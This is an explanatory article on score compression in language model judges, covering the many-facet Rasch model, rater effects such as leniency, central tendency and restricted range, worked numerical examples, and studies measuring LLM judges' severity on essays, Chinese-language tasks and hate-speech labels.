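# Score compression in language model judges and what rater-effect models reveal about it

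## Judges, rating scales and the Rasch model

Score compression occurs when scores vary less than the quality of the work being scored. A teacher who gives nearly every essay a B compresses scores, and so does a language model that gives nearly every answer 8 out of 10. Compression by language models matters because people now use them to grade other models' answers, student essays and clinical tests, and then act on the scores. Researchers in educational measurement, the field concerned with tests and examinations, have studied the same fault in human raters for decades. One of their main tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which statistically separates the quality of a piece of work from the habits of whoever scored it.

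### Scoring one answer at a time

A language model judge is a model prompted to score a piece of work. The prompt contains the work and usually the question behind it, a rubric that describes good work, and a numerical scale. The judge returns a number, sometimes with an explanation. With a typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes a step-by-step analysis, then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The template in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, adds completeness to the criteria, and requires a single integer with no explanation.

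Researchers call this pointwise judging. The judge sees no competing answer, so it must place the work on the scale using only the rubric and whatever standard it learned in training. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or, in some set-ups, declares a tie. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists a third form, listwise judging, and notes that pairwise verdicts serve mainly to evaluate models and to train them on AI feedback.

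A pairwise verdict shows which of two answers is better but not how good either one is, so two terrible answers still produce a winner. For that reason, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) assigns pointwise judging to tasks that need an absolute level, such as reward modelling (building a scorer whose numbers guide another model's training), grading against a rubric, and giving feedback to students. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) prefers pointwise judging partly because a forced choice turns judging into a multiple-choice question, and a model's biases in answering such questions can obscure its ability to judge.

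The drawback of pointwise judging is that it misses some differences that judges detect when they compare replies side by side. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a benchmark on whether judges can tell good from bad use of a user's history in a reply, tested five judges both ways on 403 pairs, each with an appropriate reply and a flawed counterpart. When the judges scored the replies separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate reply got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the flawed reply scored higher in only about 1%. When the judges saw both replies together, they picked the appropriate one 89.0% of the time. Breaking every tie at random would raise the pointwise figure to about 81%, so much of the gap comes from having to choose. The remaining eight points reflect differences that appeared in the side-by-side comparisons but not in the separate scores.

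### What goes into a score

Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, name four influences on any rating: the person's ability, the task's difficulty, the rater's severity, and how the rater applies the scale. In their example of a diving competition, divers perform different dives before a panel whose members differ in strictness, and the organisers want to know who dives best regardless of which dives and panel members each diver got. A single score is not enough to determine ability, because a harsh rater may give an excellent answer the same 3 out of 4 that a generous rater gives a middling one.

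The organisers want to know each answer's latent quality, which nobody observes directly. A rating model treats this quality as a position on a continuous line and estimates it from all the scores the answer received. The estimate also reflects any preferences the judges share. If every judge on a panel rewards length, the model will give long answers high estimates, because length can't be separated from merit using the scores alone.

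### From right-or-wrong items to rating scales

The simplest Rasch model deals with test items that a person gets either right or wrong. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, made the odds of a correct answer the product of two numbers, one belonging to the person and one to the item. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a difference:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − δ

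Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the person's ability and δ is the item's difficulty. The left side is the log odds, measured in logits. When ability equals difficulty, the log odds are 0 and P is 50%. Each logit by which ability exceeds difficulty multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so P is 73% at one logit and 88% at two.

A rating scale has more than two outcomes, but it breaks down into steps that each look like a right-or-wrong item. On a scale from 0 to 4 there are four of them: from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. For each step the model gives the odds of the higher score against the one just below it. With a term for the rater, and with θ now standing for the quality of an answer, this becomes the many-facet Rasch model. Thomas Eckes sets it out in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language testers. With δ kept as the symbol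 for difficulty, where Eckes writes β, the equation reads:

ln( Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ ) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that rater j gives answer n the score k on criterion i, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one lower.
- θₙ is the latent quality of answer n.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of criterion i. It is high where even good work seldom earns high scores.
- αⱼ is the severity of rater j. A negative value means leniency.
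- τₖ is the threshold of step k. For a rater and a criterion that both stand at 0, it is the quality at which the scores k and k−1 are equally likely.

All four terms on the right are in logits, so an analyst can compare a difference between two raters directly with a difference between two answers. A facet is any factor that systematically affects the scores. Analysts can add other facets, such as the task or the interviewer, by subtracting a term for each.

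The equation gives ratios between neighbouring scores. To get the probabilities themselves, start with a weight of 1 for the score 0. The weight of each higher score k is the exponential of the log odds summed over all the steps up to k:

weight of k = exp( k(θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ) − (τ₁ + … + τₖ) )

The probability of each score is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by probability: 0·P₀ + 1·P₁ + 2·P₂ and so on to the top of the scale.

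### A worked example

Suppose a rater of severity 0 scores an answer of quality 2 on a criterion of difficulty 0, using a scale from 0 to 4 with thresholds at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The log odds of the four steps are 2.75, 2.25, 1.75 and 1.25. Their running totals are 2.75, 5.00, 6.75 and 8.00. Exponentiating these gives weights of about 15.6, 148, 854 and 2,981 for scores of 1 to 4, and a score of 0 has a weight of 1. The weights sum to about 4,000, so the probability of a score of 4 is 2,981 in 4,000, or 74.5%. The table compares this case with one where the rater has severity 1 and one where the answer has quality 0.

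| Quality | Severity | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | <0.1% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 21.4% | 74.5% | 3.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8% | 4.6% | 16.2% | 34.3% | 44.0% | 3.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 11.2% | 23.6% | 30.4% | 23.6% | 11.2% | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 44.0% | 34.3% | 16.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.84 |

The same logit of severity lowers the good answer's score by 0.54 points and the average answer's by 1.16, because the good answer is already near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to move. Differences in quality also have less effect there. With a rater of severity 0, going from quality 0 to quality 2 adds 1.70 points to the expected score, but going from 2 to 4 adds only 0.26. Some bunching at the ends therefore occurs on any scale with a highest and a lowest value, even with a faultless rater. Raw averages hide this bunching, while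 estimates in logits do not have this ceiling.

A residual is the observed score minus the expected score. If the answer of quality 2 receives a 2, the residual is −1.70 for the rater of severity 0 and −1.16 for the rater of severity 1. Analysts usually divide a residual by the standard deviation that the model predicts for that score, here 0.56 and 0.91, which gives standardised residuals of about −3.0 and −1.3. The Council of Europe guide treats values beyond 2 in either direction as significantly unexpected, so a 2 is unusual enough to check from the first rater but ordinary from the second. Averaging the squared standardised residuals for each rater shows whether that rater's scores scatter more or less than the model predicts.

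### What the scores must share, and where zero lies

The equation depends only on the combination θ − δ − α, so an answer of quality 2 scored by a rater of severity 1 has the same chance of each score as an answer of quality 1 scored by a rater of severity 0 on the same item. To separate quality from severity, an analyst needs raters whose assignments overlap. Linacre and colleagues warn against having one rater score every performance on the first item and another score every performance on the second, because if the averages differ, the analyst can't tell whether the item was harder or the rater stricter. They recommend rotating raters so that chains of shared items and examinees connect them all. This is easy with language model judges, since every judge can score every answer on every criterion.

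Overlap determines the differences in severity between raters but not the zero point. By convention, analysts set the panel's average severity to 0, so each rater's severity is relative to the others'. Detecting generosity shared by the whole panel therefore requires an outside reference. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, supply one by anchoring, which means fixing some parameters at values that come from human scores. They had nine language models answer a ten-item questionnaire about social media comments. They then fixed each comment's hatefulness and each item's difficulty at the values from human annotators and estimated the models' severities, which put those severities on the human scale.

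### Where the models came from

Wright, in *The origin of the Rasch model*, traces the first of these models to 1951, when Denmark's Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 former pupils who had received extra teaching for serious reading difficulties. The pupils had read harder texts as they improved, so their results reflected the text as much as the reader. The mathematician Georg Rasch found a way to separate the two for counts of misread words, and by 1953 he had a counterpart for right-or-wrong items in intelligence tests. Rasch most valued the property that an analyst can estimate the items' difficulties without knowing the persons' abilities, and vice versa, because the observed totals replace the unknown values. David Andrich extended the model to ordered rating categories in 1978. Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, a dissertation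 at the University of Chicago, added the rater.

### Why testing bodies model raters

Human ratings help decide university admission, graduation, professional certification and immigration (Eckes, 2017, *Rater effects*). The usual safeguard is to train the raters, have two of them score each performance, and report how well they agree, but this often fails. In the Council of Europe guide, Eckes analyses a German language examination in which 18 trained specialists scored 307 essays at four levels. The raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the spread among the examinees. After adjustment for the essays each rater received, the harshest rater's scores averaged 1.23 points below the most lenient rater's, a difference of more than one level. One examinee averaged 4.33, which rounds to the second-highest level, but a rater of average severity would have been expected to give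 4.84, which rounds to the highest.

Raters can agree closely because they share a bias. Two raters in that examination gave identical levels to 60% of their shared essays, with a correlation of 0.84, which put them among the best-matched pairs on the panel. By the model's estimates, they were also the two harshest raters.

Differences in rater severity vary in size from one examination to the next. In the journal issue that Eckes introduced, Margaret Wu analysed 20 raters of a university entrance essay and found that the most severe and most lenient differed by a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 8. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores* covers a laboratory certification in which 18 examiners trained together for three hours and agreed on the criteria. Two candidates each earned 64 points out of 75, but their estimated abilities differed by 0.82 logits because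 one of them had drawn far more lenient examiners. That difference is less than twice its standard error of 0.48, so correcting for severity remains uncertain for any one pair of candidates.

Many organisations nevertheless do not use the model. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* (2009), a note for users of the standard software, contrasts two views of raters. Medical boards treat raters as independent experts, each with their own stable standard, and correct for the differences. School systems want essay graders to behave like scoring machines, care little about individual results, and see no need for corrections as long as random error is small.

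### The same model with language model judges

A language model judge run without random sampling should return the same score for the same prompt, but two such judges can still differ systematically, for example in severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) therefore fitted the many-facet model to scores from 17 open-weight judges, run without sampling. Each judge had rated 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A separate fit to eight human raters' scores for the same summaries gave a second set of quality estimates, which correlated with the judges' set at 0.37.

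They then used the residuals to find which summaries were hard to score. For every summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute residuals across the panel. A large average means the scores were far from what the Rasch model predicted from quality, severity and criterion. The averages for humans and judges correlated at only 0.15. The judges' residuals were largest on consistency and the humans' on coherence, which a comparison of average scores would not have shown.

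The basic model has no parameter for score compression. It gives each rater one number, severity, and gives all raters the same thresholds. A rater's scores affect the severity estimate only through their total, as the Winsteps note explains. Suppose two judges score the same ten answers from 0 to 4. One gives every answer a 2, and the other gives five answers a 0 and five a 4. Both totals are 20, so both judges receive the same severity, even though the first did not distinguish between the answers at all and the second separated them as widely as the scale allows. The difference appears only in the residuals unless the analyst lets the thresholds vary by rater, as Linacre and colleagues proposed in 1990, or adds a parameter for how widely each rater spreads the scores.

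## Leniency, central tendency and restricted range told apart

The two judges with the same total of 20 differ in the spread of their scores but not in their level. Research on human raters has separate names for faults of level and faults of spread. However, researchers have not always used these names in the same way, and whether a rater counts as faulty can depend on the definition they choose.

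### Faults of level

A severe rater consistently scores too low, and a lenient rater consistently scores too high. Eckes allows this to be measured against either the scores of the other raters or benchmark scores, which usually come from a group of experts who have reached a consensus. The same judge can therefore be severe compared with other language models and lenient compared with human experts.

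Older work often used the midpoint of the scale instead. Kneeland, who seems to have coined the term "lenient" in 1929, applied it to raters whose average lay well above the midpoint, and in 1931 Ford added "severe" for those who kept to the low end. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, traced this history and reviewed more than 20 articles from three psychology journals of the late 1970s. Some articles defined leniency against the true performance of the person rated, others against the midpoint. In practice, most researchers compared the average rating with the midpoint, which requires no outside information. But this assumes that average performance falls in the middle of the scale, and employers select and train staff to perform better than that. The same problem arises when a judge scores a strong model's answers, since an accurate average may be well above 3 out of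 5.

The choice of statistic can reverse a finding. Saal and his co-authors asked police sergeants to rate their subordinates on two kinds of rating form, to see which produced better ratings. One form showed less leniency when they compared average ratings with the midpoint and when they tested whether the sergeants' averages differed from one another, but the other showed less when they measured how skewed the ratings were. These statistics measure different things. If half of a panel is generous and half is harsh, the overall average may fall on the midpoint while the raters differ greatly.

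### Faults of spread

Central tendency, or centrality, means pulling scores toward the middle of the scale. Korman's widely used 1971 textbook definition describes raters who place everything around the middle or the mean of the scale and avoid the extremes. Saal and colleagues point out that the middle and the mean often differ. A rater who gives nearly everyone a 4 or a 5 out of 5 stays close to their own mean but far from the middle. Saal and colleagues therefore proposed using "central tendency" only for scores that cluster around the midpoint and "restriction of range" for scores that cluster around any point, which makes central tendency one form of range restriction.

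Later work distinguishes central tendency from restricted range in different ways. Eckes also calls central tendency a special case of restricted range, but then describes restricted range as clustering around a point away from the centre, which would exclude central tendency. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) treats the two as separate effects, and its example of centrality is a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Research on language model judges has adopted the older vocabulary. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) uses "central tendency" for scores that gather toward the centre because the judge avoids extreme ratings. Saal and colleagues' usage is the clearest of these because it separates how narrow the band of scores is from where the band lies.

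None of these descriptions accounts for the quality of the work, and a rater who gives only middling scores may have received only middling essays. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, account for quality by defining centrality as a reduction in the spread of examinees' scores that is "not expected given the variability of their performances". They attach a similar condition to severity. Yue (2011), in a dissertation on detecting centrality, describes how such a rater scores average work accurately, weak work too high and strong work too low.

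The opposite of central tendency is extremity, in which a rater pushes scores toward the ends of the scale and exaggerates the differences between pieces of work. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) arranges the common rater effects along three dimensions, from harshness to leniency, from centrality to extremism, and from accuracy to randomness. Restricted range has no opposite fault, because its opposite is telling people or answers apart, which is the purpose of rating.

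Level and spread also vary separately among human raters. In *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, Eckes and Jin (2021) estimated both, as severity and centrality, for the raters in two sets of essay scores from German university admissions. Severity and centrality were moderately correlated in one set and uncorrelated in the other, so a rater's severity does not reliably predict their centrality.

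*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) lists other rater effects, including randomness, severity that changes with circumstances, and halo. Halo is the failure to distinguish between different criteria within one piece of work, so it concerns differences between criteria rather than between answers.

### Ten answers and three judges

A small invented data set shows how the three distortions differ. Ten answers have reference scores from 1 to 5, two at each level, which we assume are exactly right. Three judges score them on the same scale. In the table, the standard deviation measures the spread of the scores, and the slope is how many points a judge's score rises, on average, for each one-point rise in the reference score. The last column counts how many of the 45 pairs of answers have the same score.

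| Scorer | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Slope | Correlation with reference | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Lenient judge | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 1.17 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 9 |
| Central judge | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 17 |
| Restricted judge | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 21 |

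The mean reveals the lenient judge but not the central one, whose mean equals the reference's. The central judge's scores have a low standard deviation, but so do the restricted judge's. The mean and standard deviation together show that the central judge's scores fall in a narrow band in the middle of the scale, while the restricted judge's fall in a narrow band at the top. The restricted judge is also lenient, since its mean is 1.4 points above the reference's.

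The judges are easier to tell apart by their errors, calculated by subtracting the reference score from each judge's score. As the reference rises from 1 to 5, the lenient judge's errors are +1, +1, +1, +1 and 0, constant until the top of the scale. The central judge's errors are +1, +1, 0, −1 and −1, the pattern Yue describes. The restricted judge's errors are +3, +2, +1, +1 and 0. They also fall as the reference rises, but they never turn negative because the judge's scores all lie at the top of the scale.

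With real data, this test depends on the accuracy of the reference scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) calls it "scale compression" when a judge scores weak essays above the human score and strong essays below it, and notes that errors in the human scores produce the same pattern through regression to the mean. The essays with the highest human scores include some that a human overrated by chance, and an accurate judge will score those lower. If a quarter of the variance in the reference scores is random error, a judge that tracks true quality perfectly will show a slope of 0.75 instead of 1. *LLM Judges as Raters* corrects for this by using two independent human ratings of each essay. The first sorts the essays into bands, and the second serves as the reference within each band, so that chance errors in the sorting no longer count against the judge.

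### Why correlation hardly registers the loss

The reference separates 40 of the 45 pairs. The restricted judge ties 16 of those 40, losing 40% of the distinctions, yet its correlation with the reference is still 0.87. The central judge loses 30% and has a correlation of 0.89. A reader who saw only the correlations would probably consider all three judges good.

This happens because correlation subtracts each scorer's mean and divides by each scorer's standard deviation, which removes differences in level and spread. It then measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. The restricted judge's scores rise only once, from 4 to 5, but because that step is in the right place, the points still lie fairly close to a line. Kendall's tau-b, which measures agreement between rankings and accounts for ties, falls somewhat further, to 0.95 for the lenient judge, 0.84 for the central one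 and 0.77 for the restricted one.

Counting exact matches doesn't distinguish the three judges' faults either, because each judge gives the reference score to exactly two answers out of ten. The Council of Europe's guide distinguishes consensus, where raters give the same score, from consistency, where they put the work in the same order. One pair of raters in its German examination agreed on the level of only 24% of their 21 shared essays, although their scores correlated at 0.66. In all 16 disagreements, the same rater gave the higher level. The low consensus came from a difference in severity, which had little effect on the correlation. A difference in spread wouldn't affect a consistency measure either.

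A judge can also have a large standard deviation and still lose distinctions between answers. Suppose an extreme judge scores the ten answers 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5. Its standard deviation is 1.79, which is larger than the reference's, but it ties 13 pairs because it no longer separates 1 from 2 or 4 from 5. Because it uses only three of the five available scores, its range is restricted under a definition that counts score values, but not under one that requires clustering around a single point.

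### When the answers really are alike

Suppose now that the ten answers are all good, with reference scores of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5. A judge that gives exactly these scores has a mean of 4.4, a standard deviation of 0.49 and 21 tied pairs. Its results match the restricted judge's exactly, but this judge has made no mistake. The spread is narrow because the answers themselves vary little in quality, which is called range restriction of the sample.

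No statistic computed from one judge's scores alone can tell these two cases apart. Saal and colleagues make the same point about high averages, noting that weight lifters should get high ratings for strength. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish encountered the problem when 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7. Most raters seldom used the low scores and often gave a 7, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. The summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to distinguish the levels, and the distribution of scores fits both explanations.

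Telling the explanations apart requires other scores for the same work. As with severity, comparing a rater with other raters misses any fault that the whole panel shares. An outside standard could reveal such a fault, but good ones are scarce. According to Jin and Eckes, a rater and an expert group have typically both scored only a small set of performances. The organisers may also have picked those performances to represent particular levels, in which case the spread in the set is little guide to the spread in ordinary work.

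### A lenient judge at the ceiling

The lenient judge in the table adds one point to every reference score. On a scale without an upper limit, it would have given 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6. The standard deviation would then equal the reference's, the correlation would be 1, and only the five original pairs would tie. The lower standard deviation, lower correlation and extra ties in the table all come from the cap at 5, which turns the two 6s into 5s and ties the best answers with the second best.

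Leniency therefore compresses scores only when the top of the scale limits how far it can raise them, and severity only when the bottom limits how far it can lower them. The amount of compression depends on the answers as well as the judge. If the reference scores had run only from 1 to 4, adding one point would not have compressed them. If the judge had added three points to the original ten scores, it would have given two 4s and eight 5s, with 29 tied pairs. That is more than the restricted judge's 21, although this judge is purely lenient. An observer could not tell from the scores alone whether such a judge cannot distinguish good answers or can distinguish them but has no higher scores left to give.

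### Shrinkage without loss

Central tendency can also be harmless. Imagine a judge that shrinks every distance from the midpoint to 40% of its proper size and reports the result with decimals:

score = 3 + 0.4 × (reference − 3)

Answers with reference scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 receive 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8. The standard deviation drops to 0.57, below that of the central judge in the table, but the correlation with the reference is exactly 1, and only the five original pairs tie. This holds for any rule of the form score = a + b × quality with b greater than 0, because multiplying differences in quality by a positive b can shrink them but cannot remove or reverse them. Anyone who knows a and b can recover the original values by subtracting a and dividing by b.

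Rounding these scores to whole numbers gives 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which are the central judge's scores. The shrinkage alone removed no distinctions, but the rounding then removed 12. Without the shrinkage, rounding would have changed nothing, because the reference scores are already whole numbers. The restricted judge's scores arise the same way. The rule 3.5 + 0.3 × reference gives 3.8, 4.1, 4.4, 4.7 and 5.0, which round to 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5.

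Noise does similar damage even when a judge reports decimals. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and two answers are one point apart on the reference scale. Without shrinkage, the better answer gets the higher score about 92% of the time. If shrinkage reduces the gap to 0.4 points and the noise stays the same, that falls to about 71%. If the judge instead misperceives the quality first and then shrinks everything, the error shrinks along with the gap, and the figure stays at 92%.

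Random error can also hide compression because it inflates the standard deviation, as Yue warns. A judge that halves every difference between the ten answers and then adds random error with a variance of 1.5 would be expected to produce scores with a standard deviation of 1.41, the same as the reference. But three quarters of the variance in its scores would be noise, and their correlation with the reference would be only 0.5.

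Compression therefore loses information about which answer is better only when combined with rounding, noise, or a ceiling or floor. But compression alone can make absolute scores wrong. If the pass mark is 4, the judge with the factor of 0.4 passes none of the ten answers, although it ranks them perfectly and four of them deserve to pass. Stretching the scores back would correct this, but the user needs enough reference scores to estimate the factor.

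## How lenient or severe language model judges are

Leniency compresses scores at the top of the scale and severity compresses them at the bottom, so the direction of a judge's bias determines which answers it fails to separate. Studies of student essays mostly find that language model judges are severe, while studies of model outputs disagree with one another. A common belief is that judges are lenient, and some papers support it. *Judging the Judges* (2024) described a leniency bias in models that mark other models' answers right or wrong, and *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reported a strong positive bias.

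### Twelve judges on the same essays

The most detailed evidence comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli from August 2026. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school examination. Eleven also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection released in 2012. The twelfth did not because its provider withdrew access partway through the study. Each judge scored every essay three times.

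ENEM awards up to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies, for a total of 0 to 1000. Eleven of the twelve judges averaged below the human scores. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, while the most severe judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. The 219-point gap between these two judges is about 44 points per competency, more than a full step of the scale. The table shows six of the judges, and its last column gives quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement.

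| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .25 |

The human scores for ENEM come from websites where students submit practice essays. Each essay has one set of marks, with no record of who gave them. If those markers were generous, every judge looks harsher than it is, although the differences between judges stay the same. The ASAP scores are a better reference because two trained raters scored each essay independently. All eleven judges averaged below these raters on all four sets of essays, by 1% to 42% of the score range. Even Llama 3.3, the lenient judge on ENEM, averaged 19% below.

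The two trained ASAP raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range in any set, while the most and least severe judges differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven judges are more likely than two raters to include an extreme one, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found the judges' severities 8 to 15 times as spread out, though a standard deviation based on two people is a rough estimate. Trained raters on other panels sometimes differ as much as the judges did. In the German examination that Eckes analysed, the harshest and most lenient specialists were 41% of the score range apart.

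### What correlation and kappa register

The correlations between judge and human scores were all between .47 and .56, regardless of the judge's severity. Correlation does not measure differences in average score, so a user who chose Sonnet 4.6 over Sonnet 4.5 for its slightly higher correlation would unknowingly lower the average essay's score by 133 points.

Weighted kappa depends partly on severity. It is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the reference score for the same answer, and the denominator is what that average would be if the scores were paired at random. The ratio simplifies to:

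kappa = 2 × covariance / (judge's variance + reference variance + (difference in means)²)

The covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and severity affects kappa through the difference in means. The ten reference scores used earlier, two at each level from 1 to 5, have a variance of 2. A judge that reproduces those scores has a kappa of 4/4 = 1. If it scores every answer one point lower, on a scale with room for that, kappa falls to 4/5 = 0.80. Scoring every answer one point higher also gives 0.80, because the difference in means is squared. The central judge from the earlier example, whose mean equals the reference's, has a kappa of 1.6/2.4 = 0.67.

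A low kappa can come from severity, leniency, compression or poor ranking, and kappa alone doesn't show which. In the audit, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are 91 points apart in severity but have almost the same kappa. Opus 4.6 and Nova Lite are equally severe, but one has nearly twice the kappa of the other.

Since severity lowers kappa, correcting for it might change which judge agrees best with humans. Sunkavalli tested this by estimating each judge's offsets on half of the ENEM essays, subtracting them from its scores on the other half, and ranking the judges by kappa before and after. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was .029, below the .107 needed to distinguish a reversal from chance. This result rules out only large effects, because the kappas of all twelve judges lie within .20 of one another.

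### How stable a judge's severity is

A judge's severity depends on its prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, about one pair of judges in twenty changed order. Rewording the English rubric reversed more than one pair in five, which failed the stability criterion set in advance. Asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five competency scores also moved some judges by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and not all in the same direction. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had little effect. Setting it to zero changed average scores by at most 9 points.

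New versions of a model can change its severity much more:

| Change of version | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 0.74 standard deviations even if the students wrote equally well. The judges ran on a hosted platform, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts.

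Sunkavalli had expected such shifts to leave kappa unchanged, but kappa also changed in four of the five cases. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would detect four of the five severity shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift requires about 100 essays. Averaging repeated scores from one version doesn't help, because every repetition has the same offset.

### Ten models and two certified raters

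A smaller study also found the human raters more lenient than most of the models. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, collected 120 texts from 30 American college students of Mandarin, who each did four tasks from the Advanced Placement Chinese examination. Two certified raters and ten models scored every text from 0 to 6 overall and on task completion, delivery and language use. One of the raters gave the models scored examples beforehand. The table gives the severity estimates in logits, where negative values mean leniency.

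| Rater | Overall scores | Trait scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater 2 | −0.81 | −0.55 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| Human rater 1 | −0.20 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
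| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.76 |

On the trait scores, both human raters were more lenient than every model. On the overall scores, all ten models were harsher than the second human rater, but two of them, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were more lenient than the first. The two humans differed in severity by 0.61 logits, so a study that used only one of them could have reached a different conclusion about those two models.

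Many neighbouring models are too close to separate, because the standard errors are 0.11 logits for the overall scores and 0.06 for the trait scores. The published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), advises against ranking models on so small a sample.

### When a high score is bad news

Sachdeva and Boudol measured severity on a scale that humans had already calibrated. Their corpus contains 50,070 social media comments, labelled by 11,143 people on ten questions ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. To compare severities, they used 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. All nine of their main models were less severe than the median human.

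These models were strict in the everyday sense, in that they called comments insulting or hateful more readily than the median human did. They count as lenient in the Rasch model because a severe rater is one who gives low scores, and high scores on this scale mean more hatefulness. Unlike leniency in essay grading, this result is therefore not evidence that models are generous to the people they rate.

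GPT-5.4 was the most severe of the nine at −0.18 logits. GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76, and Llama 3.3 70B was lower. The 0.58-logit gap between the first two means that, for the same comment and question, GPT-OSS's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's.

Across a wider set of 33 models, severity correlated at .52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, with more capable models tending to flag less readily. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest possible reasons including changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models and better judgement of nuance, but the correlation doesn't show which of these are responsible. Capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in severity, and models from the same provider often differed widely.

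A model's severity also varies by question, which a single value does not show. Relative to their own general severity, all nine models applied the overall label of hate speech more readily, but they were generally less ready to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, one comment told an immigrant, in profane terms, to learn the language. About 65% of humans called it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models.

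The four least capable models flagged comments less readily when the list of questions began with genocide instead of sentiment. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted.

### Judges of model outputs

Most findings of leniency come from studies in which judges score other models' work. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models rated their own and one another's assessments of merchant risk. Their scores averaged 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. One model scored its own work 0.31 points lower than the other judges did, but still 0.20 points higher than the experts did.

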